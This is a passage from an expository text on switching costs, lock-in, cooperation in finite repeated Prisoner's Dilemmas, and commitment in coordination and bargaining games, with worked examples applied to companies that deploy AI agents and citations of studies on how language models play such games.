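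If the ten-day figure is right, the threshold rule implies that only expectations can explain why the old layout persists, because a typist with years of work ahead isn't frozen and a joint move would easily repay its cost. That explanation was plausible when the layout was built into the machine. On a modern computer, anyone can change the layout in the settings, although the common one still has an advantage on shared computers. QWERTY's survival now suggests that the gain is smaller than David believed, that retraining costs more, or that people keep using QWERTY out of habit.

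The economist Brian Arthur gave the general argument in 1989, using a table of payoffs for two technologies that become more valuable as more people adopt them. The first adopter gets 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, and so chooses A. That makes A more attractive to the next adopter, and everyone ends up with A, even though B would have been better with enough users.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, reply that an outcome can depend on its history without being a failure. They separate three degrees of this *path dependence*. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. In the second, the choice turns out to be inferior, but nobody could have known that at the time. In the third, people knew of a better option and could feasibly have switched to it, but did not. Only the third is a market failure. By this test,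 QWERTY's critics would have to show that Dvorak is better and that some workable arrangement would make the switch worth its cost.

If everyone's payoff depends on the final number of users, B is the better choice once there are more than 30. Liebowitz and Margolis point out in reply to Arthur that if all the adopters can see this, choosing B together is a Nash equilibrium. But in Arthur's example, choosing A together is an equilibrium too, because someone who adopts B alone gets 4, while the A users get at least 10. So each adopter has to expect the others to choose B, as well as know that it is better.

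Their stronger argument is that someone may profit from solving the problem. They calculate that, with 100 expected adopters, an owner of B could spend up to 2,090 on attracting the early ones, while an owner of A could spend only 1,450, so the owner of the better technology can outbid its rival. The argument is weaker for an open message format, because it has no owner to collect the later profits.

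They also offer a case where a head start did not last. Sony began selling its Betamax video recorders in 1975 and had almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years. The rival VHS format, which used a larger cassette and could record for longer, was outselling Betamax within months of its American launch in 1977. Buyers can therefore leave an early leader for a product they prefer, but switching costs were low in this case because the market was still young and most later buyers had no tapes to replace.

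The main disagreement is about what to count as a cost. Liebowitz and Margolis include the expense of organising a switch, so if that exceeds what the switch is worth, they see no failure. This keeps critics from comparing the real world with an imaginary one in which agreement takes no effort. But it can also excuse any bad pattern, because one can always say that changing it must have been too expensive. To avoid this, one has to estimate the cost of organising independently, instead of inferring it from the fact that nobody switched.

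The 100-day case where both companies use R is plausibly a failure in this sense. Both know the payoffs, a joint move would bring in 400 for a cost of 60, and only two parties have to agree. The 12-day case is not a failure, because a joint move would lose money even if agreeing cost nothing.

### Habit, sunk costs and contracts

People also keep to old choices when they would lose little by changing. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) found in a series of experiments that people stuck with the existing option disproportionately often. They also found that the same bias was substantial in faculty members' choices of health plans and retirement programmes. This bias may also lead the managers of an AI system to leave its instructions unchanged.

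Persistence alone doesn't show whether a pattern comes from habit or a switching cost. Guney and Richter point out that if an agent would keep whichever of two options it already had, an observer can't tell which one it prefers. They also prove that when every change has the same cost ε, an outcome is an equilibrium exactly when it is an equilibrium of some ordinary game whose payoffs differ from the original by at most ε/2. A pattern that seems to result from a switching cost of 30 could therefore also come from companies that misjudge their payoffs by up to 15. A better test is to remove the cost. A company isn't locked in if it keeps its old policy even when somebody else pays for the change, the gain is clear and no partner has to move as well.

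Sunk-cost reasoning means staying with something because of what one has already spent on it. A company that paid $9,600 to train its current model can't get the money back by keeping the model, so that expense doesn't belong in ε. Past spending matters only if it changes future costs. As Liebowitz and Margolis note, a firm that already owns its equipment will rationally keep using an inferior technology if running it costs less than buying and running the new one. The costs in Dixit's model are also future costs. The firm hesitates because it won't be able to recover them once it has paid.

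A binding contract affects a company's own calculation the way a switching cost does. If a company that abandons R has to pay its partner a penalty of 20 on top of its own cost of 30, it will move only for a gain above 50. But the partner receives the penalty, so it is not a loss for the two companies together, and the partner can waive it. If both companies want to move to L, they can cancel the contract, but they still have to pay for the new software and the tests.

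## Cooperation: the cost of cheating against the cost of punishing

A switching cost can keep two companies' agents cooperating even when no contract requires it, but it can also keep a company from responding when its partner cheats. In their 2000 article, Lipman and Wang showed that the payoffs determine which effect is stronger in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round. With a small cost and short rounds, the agents can cooperate for the whole contract in Prisoner's Dilemma A, while in B they defect from the first day.

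### How the cost blocks the usual argument

When changing strategy costs nothing, agents that reason by backward induction and know which day is last will defect every day. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, proves this in two steps. On the last day, defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating. On any earlier day, the agent's current action doesn't affect later payoffs, so defecting is again better.

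A switching cost undermines both steps. It can exceed the gain from cheating on the last day, as in the 100-day contract. It also makes today's action affect later payoffs, because an agent that cooperates today will incur the cost tomorrow only if it defects.

Lock-in helps cooperation near the end of the game. If two agents are still cooperating when too little time is left for either to gain from changing strategy, they will cooperate to the end. Reaching that point is difficult because earlier there is enough time to gain from cheating.

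### The two incentives

In a general Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs of the player choosing the row are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | a | d |
| **Defect** | c | b |

Here c > a > b > d. Lipman and Wang call c − a the *incentive to cheat*, which is what a player gains per unit of time by defecting on a cooperator. They call b − d the *incentive to punish*, which is what a player gains by defecting against a defector instead of continuing to cooperate. A company that punishes a cheat in this way raises its own payoff from d to b, and its threat to punish is credible only if this gain covers the switching cost.

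The incentive to cheat is 1 in A and 2 in B, and the incentive to punish is 2 in A and 1 in B. Suppose the switching cost is 2 and payoffs are per day. The next table shows the net gain from each change, assuming the other company doesn't change afterwards.

| Days left | A: cheating | A: punishing | B: cheating | B: punishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
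| 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 8 | 18 | 18 | 8 |

In A, cheating is profitable only with more than 2 days left, and punishing at least breaks even with 1 day or more left. So whenever a company could profit from cheating, its partner can punish it without losing money. In B, cheating is profitable with more than 1 day left, but punishing breaks even only with 2 days or more left. A company that cheats with 1.5 days left keeps its gain, because its partner would lose money by punishing it.

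### Game A: cooperation can last

Lipman and Wang's Theorem 1 covers games like A, where the incentive to punish is strictly greater than the incentive to cheat. Let M be the length of the whole game. Under the theorem, there is a positive number K such that, for every ε between 0 and M(c − a) and every period length Δ below Kε, there is a subgame perfect equilibrium in which both players cooperate in every period. The upper limit on ε is what a player would gain by cheating throughout the game if the other player never responded.

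The proof constructs a policy and shows that neither player gains by departing from it. Each player starts by cooperating and continues as long as both cooperated in the previous round. If either player defected, each one defects when enough time is left for defecting to cover the switching cost, and otherwise repeats its own last action.

Suppose the companies can change their agents every 0.8 days, so that a 100-day contract has 125 rounds. Here is what a company in A earns over the rest of the contract if both have cooperated so far:

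| Days left | Keeps cooperating | Cheats now | Partner's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 9.6 | 6.0 | Defects at its next chance |
| 2.4 | 7.2 | 4.4 | Defects at its next chance |
| 1.6 | 4.8 | 4.4 | None |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.2 | None |

With 2.4 days left, for example, a player who cheats earns 4 a day for 0.8 days and then 2 a day for 1.6 days, minus the switching cost of 2. With 1.6 days left, the partner's next chance to respond comes too late, but by then cheating isn't worthwhile anyway.

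An agent that cheats at an earlier date gains 0.8 in its first round of cheating, loses 2 to the switching cost, and then loses 1 a day for the rest of the contract. Defecting from the start avoids the switching cost, which doesn't apply to the first action, but it yields only 201.6 over the contract, compared with 300 from cooperation.

In A, the rounds don't have to be very short. The policy in the proof works as long as cheating for one round gains no more than the switching cost, so with a cost of 2, rounds can last up to 2 days. In the 100-day contract with a cost of 3, agents can therefore cooperate throughout if their companies can revise them daily or hourly, but not if they can revise them only every ten days.

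Theorem 1 shows only that the switching cost makes cooperation possible. Whether the companies achieve it depends on their expectations. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium in A, because a company that expects its partner to defect whatever happens does best to defect from the start. Once both are defecting, a company that switches alone pays 2 to do so, and its payoff falls from 2 a day to 0. Lipman and Wang note that the game also has many equilibria with payoffs in between.

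### Game B: cooperation unravels

Theorem 2 covers games like B, where the incentive to cheat is the larger of the two. For every period length and almost every ε, the only subgame perfect equilibrium outcome is mutual defection in every period. The exceptions are switching costs at which a player has a chance to change exactly when indifferent between changing and not changing. This doesn't happen in the example, because with rounds of 0.8 days no chance to change comes with exactly 2 days left.

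With 0.8 days left, nobody changes anything. With 1.6 days left, a company whose partner is cheating would gain 1.6 by defecting and pay 2, so it puts up with the cheating. Now suppose that both companies have cooperated until 2.4 days before the end. Each one's earnings over those 2.4 days depend on both choices:

| | Partner keeps cooperating for now | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep cooperating for now** | 8.4 at most | 0 |
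| **Defect** | 10 | 0.4 |

The 10 is 5 a day for 2.4 days, minus the switching cost. The 8.4 is what a company gets if it cooperates for one more round and then defects, provided the other company hasn't defected first. Defecting immediately is better in both columns, so both companies defect and get 0.4 each. If both had kept cooperating, they would have got 7.2 each.

A company can still afford to punish cheating with 2.4 days left. But it sees cheating in that round only after the round ends, and its next chance to respond comes with 1.6 days left, when it can no longer afford to punish.

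With 3.2 days left, each company knows that both will defect from the next round on. Switching an agent that is still cooperating would cost its company 2 then, so the company may as well pay now and get the higher payoff a round earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first, where defecting costs nothing extra. Each company earns 100 over the contract, although cooperation would have earned it 300.

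The delay before a response is also why equal incentives to cheat and to punish aren't enough to sustain cooperation. Guney and Richter use a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 6 for a lone defector and 0 for its victim. Cheating and punishing each gain a player 1, and in a single game any switching cost below 1 leaves mutual defection as the only equilibrium. If two players repeat this game until a known date, Lipman and Wang's proof gives the same outcome. On the last date when punishing is worth the switching cost, cheating is too, and the other player could respond only a round later, when punishing is no longer worth it.

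Other models of cooperation in games with a known end have the same weakness. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Dynamic Games*, study players who find defecting less attractive the longer they have cooperated, for instance because they come to care about each other. Late in the game, the players cooperate because defecting no longer benefits them. Early on, they cooperate because a defector would lose a long period of future cooperation. But if a player would gain by defecting in even one period in the middle, cooperation can fail throughout much or all of the game.

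Milchtaich and Weiss show that this can't happen if a lone defector's total payoff only rises, only falls, or first falls and then rises as the defection comes later. In B, the payoff first rises and then falls. Compared with unbroken cooperation, defecting loses 5.2 with 3.2 days left, gains 2.8 with 2.4 days left, gains 1.2 with 1.6 days left, and loses 0.4 with 0.8 days left.

### When the cost is prohibitive

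It might seem that a high enough switching cost would stop anyone from cheating. Theorem 1 doesn't cover costs above M(c − a), which is 100 for the 100-day contract in A, but one can derive what happens there by the same reasoning. With daily rounds, and with the first action free, the outcomes in A are:

| Switching cost | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Mutual defection only |
| Between 1 and 198 | Cooperation throughout, mutual defection and others |
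| Above 198 | Mutual defection only |

The victim's gain from responding sets the upper limit. If one company's agent defects on the first day, the other company can respond on the second and gain 2 a day for the remaining 99 days, or 198 in total. If switching costs more than that, it won't respond, and the first day's choices will last for the whole contract. A company then gets 400 if it alone defects, 300 if both cooperate, 200 if both defect and 0 if it alone cooperates. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, so both companies choose defection. The same happens in B, as Lipman and Wang note in their proof of Theorem 2 for games in which the first actions last until the end.

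The result changes if the agents are already cooperating when the contract begins, so even the first change costs money. Cheating for all 100 days would gain a company 100 in A and 200 in B, so the cost of changing must be above those amounts to deter it. Guney and Richter likewise found in 2018 that switching costs can lead to cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma when the players start from a status quo.

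When changing strategy is prohibitively expensive, agents therefore keep doing whatever they were doing when the cost began to apply. This makes forced model replacements risky for AI systems, because a replacement that defects may cost no more than one that cooperates. If both companies replace their agents at the same time, and changing them again would be prohibitively expensive, they face the one-time dilemma even after years of honest dealing.

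### Agents that need a new policy to retaliate

Suppose the supplier's agent always reports honestly and has no way to respond when a partner misreports its numbers. To retaliate, the supplier has to pay to retrain it. Lipman and Wang's comparison applies fairly directly to such agents. With payoffs like B's, the expense of retraining doesn't protect cooperation, because the partner can wait until retraining is no longer worthwhile and then cheat.

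Unequal costs can cause the same problem in A. Suppose a change costs the manufacturer 2 and the supplier 10. The manufacturer gains by cheating when more than 2 days are left, but the supplier gains by responding only when at least 5 are left. Cooperation then unravels by the same backward reasoning, even though it would be possible if a change cost both companies 2 or both 10. Cooperation in A requires that neither company's cost be more than about twice the other's. In B, it would require each company's cost to be less than half of the other's, which is impossible. These limits are derived from the model, and they imply that a company whose approval process is much slower or more expensive than its partner's is a tempting target for cheating near the end of a contract.

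The supplier could prepare for this by keeping a tested, defecting version of its agent in reserve, but that would lower the cost of cheating as well as the cost of punishing. To lower only the cost of punishing, it has to build the response into the agent's policy, so that the agent defects only after its partner does.

### Agents that already retaliate

Many language models retaliate without retraining. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs of B. The instructions stated the number of rounds, and changing actions was free. Across the cooperation games, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after its opponent had defected. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano almost always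 defected in both cases.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a similar response in a market where two firms choose how much to produce. Their joint profit is highest when each produces 3.75, and the Nash equilibrium is 5 each. When the experimenters made one firm produce 5.625, the agent running the other firm raised its output to 5. After they cut the first firm's output to 2.5, the agent went back to 3.75.

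With agents like these, the cost of a new policy does not weaken the threat of punishment. If two copying agents play B for 30 days, a company that replaces its agent with one that always defects gets 34 instead of 90. A policy cost above 2 also removes the gain from defecting only on the last day. Agents with costly policies can therefore cooperate under the same payoffs that ruin cooperation when actions are costly.

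*Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) reaches a similar result with a different cost. In its model, using memory lowers a player's payoff. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's previous move, is a Nash equilibrium for any positive cost of memory if the game is long enough. To do better than tit-for-tat, a player has to defect at the very end, which requires using memory to count the rounds.

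The protection fails if the agent's policy already includes cheating at the end. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 percent of the time in each of the first nine rounds of Affonso's cooperation games, and never in the tenth and last. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20 percent for people in similar experiments. Affonso ran only one trial of each combination for most of the frontier models, so the rates are imprecise, but the difference between these two models is very large.

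Some models may not reason backward from a known end. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions cooperated more when the end was uncertain, but none of the models carried out backward induction. Such agents could cooperate until a known end without any switching cost. Their owners may still reason backward themselves and replace the agents before the end.

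Replacing a model can also end cooperation by accident. In Affonso's tests, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3 percent of the time and the later GPT-5 Mini 6.3 percent, so a company that upgraded could start defecting against its partners without deciding to.

Built-in retaliation doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a cooperative policy, and a switching cost can make finding one harder. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Romero and Rosokha (2017) had students write if-then rules to play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with no known last round. Everyone could revise their rules for free before each game. During a game, revisions were free for one group and cost the other five times the highest single-round payoff. Among the 74 students who had passed a strict test on the instructions, cooperation in the later games was 57 percent when these revisions were free and 27 percent when they were costly.

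Students who could revise their rules for free did so far more often during play and learned to cooperate over successive games, while students who had to pay barely improved. Both groups could write rules that retaliated automatically, so the cost of punishing is unlikely to be the main explanation. Romero and Rosokha conclude that charging for revisions limited experimentation. A company might avoid some of this problem by trying out its agent's policies in simulation before deployment, if the simulated partners behave like the real ones.

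## Commitment: who can hold out and who must adapt

A partner can easily cheat a company that can't afford to change its agent. But the cost of changing can help the company when the two sides disagree about which arrangement to use. If the other side knows that the company would lose money by changing, the company can wait for the other side to adapt. A player is *committed* to an action when the others know that it will keep that action because changing would not benefit it.

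The economist Thomas Schelling's classic example of commitment is an army that burns the bridges behind it so that it can't retreat, which makes its enemy more reluctant to attack. But if the enemy can commit to attacking before the army reaches the bridges, the enemy wins easily. In *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment*, Caruana and Einav (2008) object that economists usually decide who gets to commit by assumption, when they choose who moves first. In their own model, both sides can change their minds repeatedly at a cost, and the payoffs and switching costs determine who ends up committed.

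### From the last days back to the first

In the message-format game, each company gets 4 a day if both use the newer format L and 2 a day if both use the older format R. If their formats differ, the R user gets 1 and the L user gets 0, so the R user would gain 3 a day by moving to L, while the L user would gain only 2 a day by moving to R. Suppose the contract lasts 100 days, each company can change its agent once a day, and each change costs 31, a number chosen to avoid ties between changing and staying.

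Lipman and Wang reason backward from the end:

1. With 10 days or fewer left, nobody changes, because even a gain of 3 a day would not cover the cost.
2. With 11 to 15 days left, the R user in a mismatch moves and the L user doesn't. Both end up on L, so a company that uses L is committed to it during these days.
3. With 16 days left, the L user could cover the cost of moving to R, since 2 a day for 16 days is 32. But it knows that the R user will move to L tomorrow at the latest. By staying, it gets at least 0 today and 4 on each of the other 15 days, or 60 in total. By moving, it gets at most 2 today and 4 a day afterwards, minus 31, or 31 in total. So it stays, and the R user moves today, because waiting would only cost it a day at the better payoff.
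4. The same comparison holds with 17 days left, with 18, and so on back to the first day.

A company that starts with L therefore gets at least 396 over the contract, even if its partner starts with R. A company that starts with R gets at most 367, which is 2 for the first day plus 4 for each later day, minus 31 for the change. So both companies start with L, keep it, and get 400 each.

The comparison in the third step only requires the switching cost ε to exceed 2Δ, the most that moving to R could earn in one round. So if ε is above 2Δ but not so high that a mismatched R user would never move, the only subgame perfect equilibrium outcome is (L,L) in every round. With daily rounds, a switching cost of 2.5 is enough. If there is no switching cost, the same game has many equilibria, including some where both companies always use R and some where they stay mismatched for long stretches.

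The reasoning also applies if both agents already use R when the contract begins. A company that moves alone on the first day expects its partner to follow on the second, and gets 396 − 31 = 365, compared with 200 if both stay on R. In the model, the companies therefore leave R within a few days, and pessimistic expectations alone can't keep them on the older format for long. In practice such expectations might, because each company has to be confident that the other will reason the same way.

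### When the better format is the riskier one

The result changes if a mismatched R user gets 3 a day instead of 1. R is then risk dominant, because in a mismatch the R user gains only 1 a day by moving, while the L user gains 2. With 16 to 31 days left, only the L user would move, so both end up using R.

Now R is the format to which a company can commit itself, but neither wants to, because it would be committing to the worse outcome. What a company should do on the first day depends on what it expects of its partner:

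| | Partner starts with L | Partner starts with R |
|---|---|---|
| **Start with L** | 400 | 167 |
| **Start with R** | 201 | 200 |

The 201 is 3 on the first day and 2 a day after the partner has moved to R. The 167 is 0 on the first day and 2 a day afterwards, minus the switching cost. L is the best reply to L and R is the best reply to R, so both formats remain possible. Lipman and Wang's Theorem 4 gives the general rule for symmetric coordination games. With a small enough cost and short enough rounds, the payoff dominant equilibrium is the only outcome if it is also risk dominant. If the other equilibrium is risk dominant, the players can end up in either. (Risk dominance matters in large populations too, for different reasons.)

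### When the two sides want different formats

Surprisingly, it is easier to predict the outcome when the companies disagree about which format is better. Suppose the manufacturer prefers L and the supplier prefers R, with the manufacturer's payoff first:

| | Supplier uses L | Supplier uses R |
|---|---|---|
| **Manufacturer uses L** | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Manufacturer uses R** | 0, 0 | 1, 6 |

Game theorists call this a Battle of the Sexes, after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different activities. If each company insists on its own format, both get 0. The manufacturer would gain 1 a day by giving way, and the supplier would gain 2. Lipman and Wang call these gains the players' *incentives to blink*.

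With a switching cost of 31, the supplier gains by giving way when at least 16 days are left, but the manufacturer gains only when at least 32 are left. So with 16 to 31 days left, only the supplier gives way. With 32 days left, the manufacturer would gain 1 by giving way. But if it holds out one more day, the supplier will give way and the manufacturer will get 5 on each of the remaining 31 days. So the manufacturer holds out, and the supplier gives way at once to avoid another day at 0. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so both companies use L from the first day. The manufacturer gets 500 and the supplier 200.

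How much a company would like to win does not affect this result. If the supplier's payoff from R were 60 instead of 6, it would still have to accept L, because its gain from giving way would still be 2 a day. The manufacturer can hold out because it would gain so little by accepting the supplier's format.

Under Theorem 5, the player with the smaller incentive to blink gets its preferred equilibrium in every round, if the cost is small enough and the rounds are short enough. The theorem also covers Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. It doesn't apply when the two incentives are equal. In the example, the result also fails if the cost is above 198. The supplier couldn't recover that much even by giving way on the second day, so the first day's choices would be final and either format could be an equilibrium again.

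### The agent that costs more to change

These comparisons assume that a change costs both companies the same. If the costs differ, the outcome depends on how many days each company would need to recover the cost of giving way, which is its switching cost divided by its daily gain from giving way. The company that needs more days prevails.

| Manufacturer's cost | Supplier's cost | Days the manufacturer needs | Days the supplier needs | Format used |
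|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 31 | 31 | 15.5 | L |
| 31 | 51 | 31 | 25.5 | L |
| 31 | 81 | 31 | 40.5 | R |
| 11 | 31 | 11 | 15.5 | R |

The supplier gets its way once changing its agent costs more than twice as much as changing the manufacturer's. In general, if two companies would gain equally by giving way, the one whose agent costs more to change can hold out.

The theory suggests that this also applies to AI systems, but no one has measured it. Suppose one company has fine-tuned its model to write messages in a particular format, while its partner's agent gets the format from its instructions. The partner would probably be the one to adapt, because it only has to rewrite and retest a few lines. An agent that already handles both formats would lose almost nothing by switching, so it would give way immediately. A company can also hold out by rarely revising its agent, as some do with their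 pricing software.

If the same two companies also face a Prisoner's Dilemma, slow approval may get a company the format it wants and then leave it open to cheating by the other near the end of the contract.

### Outcomes that one player can defend

Theorem 3 extends the idea to games with any finite number of actions. Lipman and Wang call a combination of actions *defendable* by player 1 if it gives player 1 a higher payoff than any other combination in the table and if, for every other action a₂ of player 2,

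u₂(a₁\*, a₂\*) − u₂(a₁\*, a₂) ≥ u₁(a₁\*, a₂\*) − u₁(a₁\*, a₂)

Here a₁\* and a₂\* are the actions in the combination. The condition means that if player 2 departs from the combination while player 1 stays, player 2 loses at least as much as player 1 does. If the players' switching costs differ, each loss must be divided by that player's own switching cost.

| | Player 2 uses L | Player 2 uses C | Player 2 uses R |
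|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 uses U** | 5, 3 | 4, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Player 1 uses D** | 2, 5 | 1, 6 | 4, 10 |

Player 1 can defend (U,L), which gives it 5, because player 2 would lose more than player 1 by moving away: 2 against 1 if it moves to C, and 3 against 2 if it moves to R. Player 2 much prefers (D,R), which is also a Nash equilibrium and gives it 10, but it can't defend (D,R) because player 1 would lose only 1 by switching to U, while player 2 would lose 10.

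According to the theorem, if a game has a defendable combination, then for almost every small switching cost and short enough rounds, the players use that combination in every round of any subgame perfect equilibrium. Here, player 2 gets only 3.

To see why, suppose player 2 has switched from L to C while player 1 is using U. If enough time is left for player 2 to gain by returning to L, player 1 only has to wait. If too little time is left, player 1 has no reason to change either, because it is losing less than player 2. Player 2 knows that player 1 will stay with U in either case.

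No game has more than one defendable combination. If the players always get equal payoffs and no two outcomes tie, the best outcome is defendable. A game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss has no defendable combination, because the outcome player 1 likes best is the one player 2 most wants to leave. A combination can be the only outcome without being defendable. In the first message-format game, (L,L) is the only outcome, but it isn't defendable because a company that leaves it loses 3 while its partner loses 4.

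### Threats that require a change of action

The most a player could get by fixing one action in advance and letting the other player respond is its *Stackelberg payoff*, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. A switching cost can give a player even more than this, as Lipman and Wang show with the following game:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 3, 10 | 4, 4 |

Player 2, who chooses the column, does better with L whatever player 1 does, and player 1's best reply to L is U. If switching is free and the players know when the game ends, they play (U,L) in every round and player 2 gets 2. If player 2 could commit permanently to R, player 1 would reply with D and player 2 would get 4. But with a small switching cost and short rounds, the only outcome is (D,L) in every round, and player 2 gets 10.

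Player 2 gets this by threatening to move to R if player 1 uses U, to stay there until player 1 moves to D, and then to return to L. At (U,R) both players get 0. Player 2 would gain only 2 by backing down, while player 1 would gain 4 at first and then 3 by giving in. Player 1 can also be sure that player 2 will return to L afterwards, because that raises player 2's payoff from 4 to 10. Carrying out the threat requires two changes from player 2, but they are worth paying for if they raise its payoff from 2 to 10. Player 1 foresees all this and starts with D, so neither player ever pays for a change. (In the full proof, the players choose partly at random during the standoff, but it soon ends in the same way with high probability.)

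The threat is sensitive to small details. Suppose player 1 gets −1 instead of 4 at (D,R). Once the threat is imminent, player 1 prefers to give in one round early, getting 3 in each of two rounds instead of 5 in one round and −1 in the next. Player 2 then has no reason to make a costly threat before that date, so player 1 can safely keep playing U until then. With a switching cost of 31 and very short rounds, player 1 moves to D only about 10 days before the end. Caruana and Einav point out that the outcomes of both versions also depend on the dates when players can change actions being evenly spaced.

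If an AI agent's instructions already contain such a threat, the threat's credibility depends on the cost of replacing the instructions, not the cost of changing actions.

### Costs that rise towards a deadline

Sometimes only the players' final choices count, as when two firms prepare for a new market to open. In such cases, changing plans late often takes more work than changing them early. With an AI system, a change made a year before the opening might take an afternoon of editing, while the same change in the last week could mean repeating the approval process in a hurry.

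Caruana and Einav model this with an incumbent firm that can prepare to fight a newcomer, for instance by investing in extra capacity. The incumbent's payoff comes first:

| | Newcomer enters | Newcomer stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Incumbent fights** | 2, −10 | 10, 0 |
| **Incumbent doesn't fight** | 5, 3 | 12, 0 |

Time runs from 0 to 20, and the firms take turns to confirm or change their plans, with one of them deciding every 0.01 units of time. The first choice is free, and a change at time t costs t. Only the last plans determine the payoffs in the table. Again one can reason backward:

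- After time 10, nobody changes plans. The largest possible gain is the newcomer's gain from leaving a fight, which is 10.
- Between times 5 and 10, the newcomer would leave a fight, but nobody would make any other change.
- Just before time 5, an incumbent that faced entry would start to fight. This would drive the newcomer out and raise the incumbent's payoff from 5 to 10, at a cost slightly below 5.
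- At its turn just before that, the newcomer foresees the fight and gives up its plan to enter. At every earlier date it stays out for the same reason.

In the only equilibrium outcome, the incumbent doesn't fight and the newcomer doesn't enter. The incumbent gets 12, the newcomer gets 0, and neither incurs a switching cost. The newcomer wouldn't gain by waiting to enter until the threat lapses at time 5, because entry is worth only 3 to it and costs more than that after time 3.

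Neither firm could bring about this outcome by making a single irreversible choice first. If the newcomer chose first, it would enter and the incumbent would accept this, for payoffs of 5 and 3. If the incumbent chose first, it would have to fight to keep the newcomer out, and would get 10. It gets 12 only because it can wait and fight only if the newcomer enters.

As in the dispute over formats, the side that gains less by backing down wins the standoff. If both firms plan for a fight, the incumbent gains 3 by backing down and the newcomer gains 10, so the incumbent wins. If the newcomer lost only 2 in a fight instead of 10, it would hold out and the incumbent would let it in. Caruana and Einav see the same logic in the contest between Boeing and Airbus to build a very large airliner. Both firms had put resources into developing one, but the closest substitute was Boeing's own 747, so Boeing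 had more to lose from competition. Boeing backed out and Airbus launched the A380.

Caruana and Einav's main theorem is that in two-player games like this one, the order and exact timing of moves don't affect the equilibrium, as long as both players can revise their plans often enough. This holds for almost all payoffs. A perfectly symmetric Battle of the Sexes is an exception, because both players become committed at the same moment and the outcome can depend on who moves next.

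They also prove that when each player has two actions, at most one player changes plans on the equilibrium path, and only once. This can happen even when both sides know everything from the start. Suppose the incumbent gets only 6 instead of 10 if it fights and the newcomer stays out, and that unopposed entry is worth 4 to the newcomer instead of 3. The incumbent would then be willing to start a fight only until time 3, but the newcomer can profit from entering until time 4. So the incumbent prepares to fight from the beginning and abandons the plan at time 4, when entry is no longer profitable. The incumbent ends up with 12 − 4 = 8.

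Players lose less by waiting in this way when payoffs come only at the end. In another of their examples, player 1 always does better with U than with D, but player 2's best reply to U leaves player 1 with a payoff of 1. So player 1 starts with D, to which player 2's best reply is L. At time 7 the switching cost becomes too high for player 2 to leave L, and player 1 switches to U, for a payoff of 13 − 7 = 6. If payoffs came daily, as in Lipman and Wang's model, player 1 would lose too much while waiting and would have to accept the 1. The rising-cost model therefore suits a launch or a tender better than the manufacturer's and supplier's daily dealings.

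### Making oneself hard to change

If a high switching cost brings bargaining power, a company may want to raise its own. In the Battle of the Sexes above, suppose that before the contract starts, the supplier adds enough approval steps to raise its switching cost from 31 to 71, and the manufacturer sees this but doesn't raise its own. The supplier now needs 35.5 days to recover the cost of giving way, while the manufacturer needs 31. The companies therefore use R, and the supplier gets 600 instead of 200. But each change the supplier later has to make costs it 40 more, so the gain of 400 would cover the extra cost of ten changes.

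Caruana, Einav and Quint (2005), in *Multilateral bargaining with concession costs*, find the same incentive when players divide something of value. In one version, two firms share a steady flow of revenue, such as the income from patents that are useful only together, and earn nothing while their demands add up to more than the whole. If they can revise their demands often, each firm's share is

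share of firm i = εᵢ / (ε₁ + ε₂)

If lowering its demand would cost one firm 30 and the other 10, the first gets 75 percent of the flow and the second gets 25 percent. Suppose the flow is 1 a day and 40 days are left. By holding out for 75 percent, the first firm can expect 30, exactly what it would cost to lower its demand. From then on it will never concede, so its rival does better to accept 25 percent early. Caruana and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason for rigid arrangements such as posted prices, boards that are hard to convene, and shop clerks with no power to bargain.

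But if both firms triple their costs, the shares stay at 75 and 25 percent and every later change is three times as expensive. Companies that competed to make their AI agents hard to change could waste money in the same way.

Flexibility also has value of its own when the future is uncertain. Chang's *Product Switching Cost and Strategic Flexibility* studies firms that choose between flexible and dedicated production before they know what consumers will want. Their choice depends on the cost of switching designs, the extra price of flexible equipment and how much they already know about consumers. A company that expects to replace its AI model every year has a similar reason to keep changes cheap, even if this weakens its position in a dispute.

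The best cost of changing strategy may therefore be an intermediate one. Weber (2014) analyses a game in which one player announces an action and chooses how much it will have to pay to depart from it later. The other player then acts, and the first player makes its final choice. Weber works out when the first player prefers an intermediate cost to full commitment or none. EPFL's news item *New Journal Article on the Value of Commitment* gives the example of a teacher who wants a prospective assistant to work hard before being hired. A contract for the whole year would remove the assistant's reason to work hard, and a vague promise might not be believable. Paying for the first few days in advance makes the offer more credible but still lets the teacher back out.

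Weber also finds that both players can be better off if the cost of changing is wasted than if any of it goes to the other player. This may be partly because a player who would receive the payment has less reason to prevent the change.

A company can't commit itself with a rule that it is free to waive. If its own managers introduced the extra approval steps, they can drop them as soon as holding out becomes expensive. Certification by an outside body or a promise to other customers would be harder to undo.

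### Costs the other side cannot see

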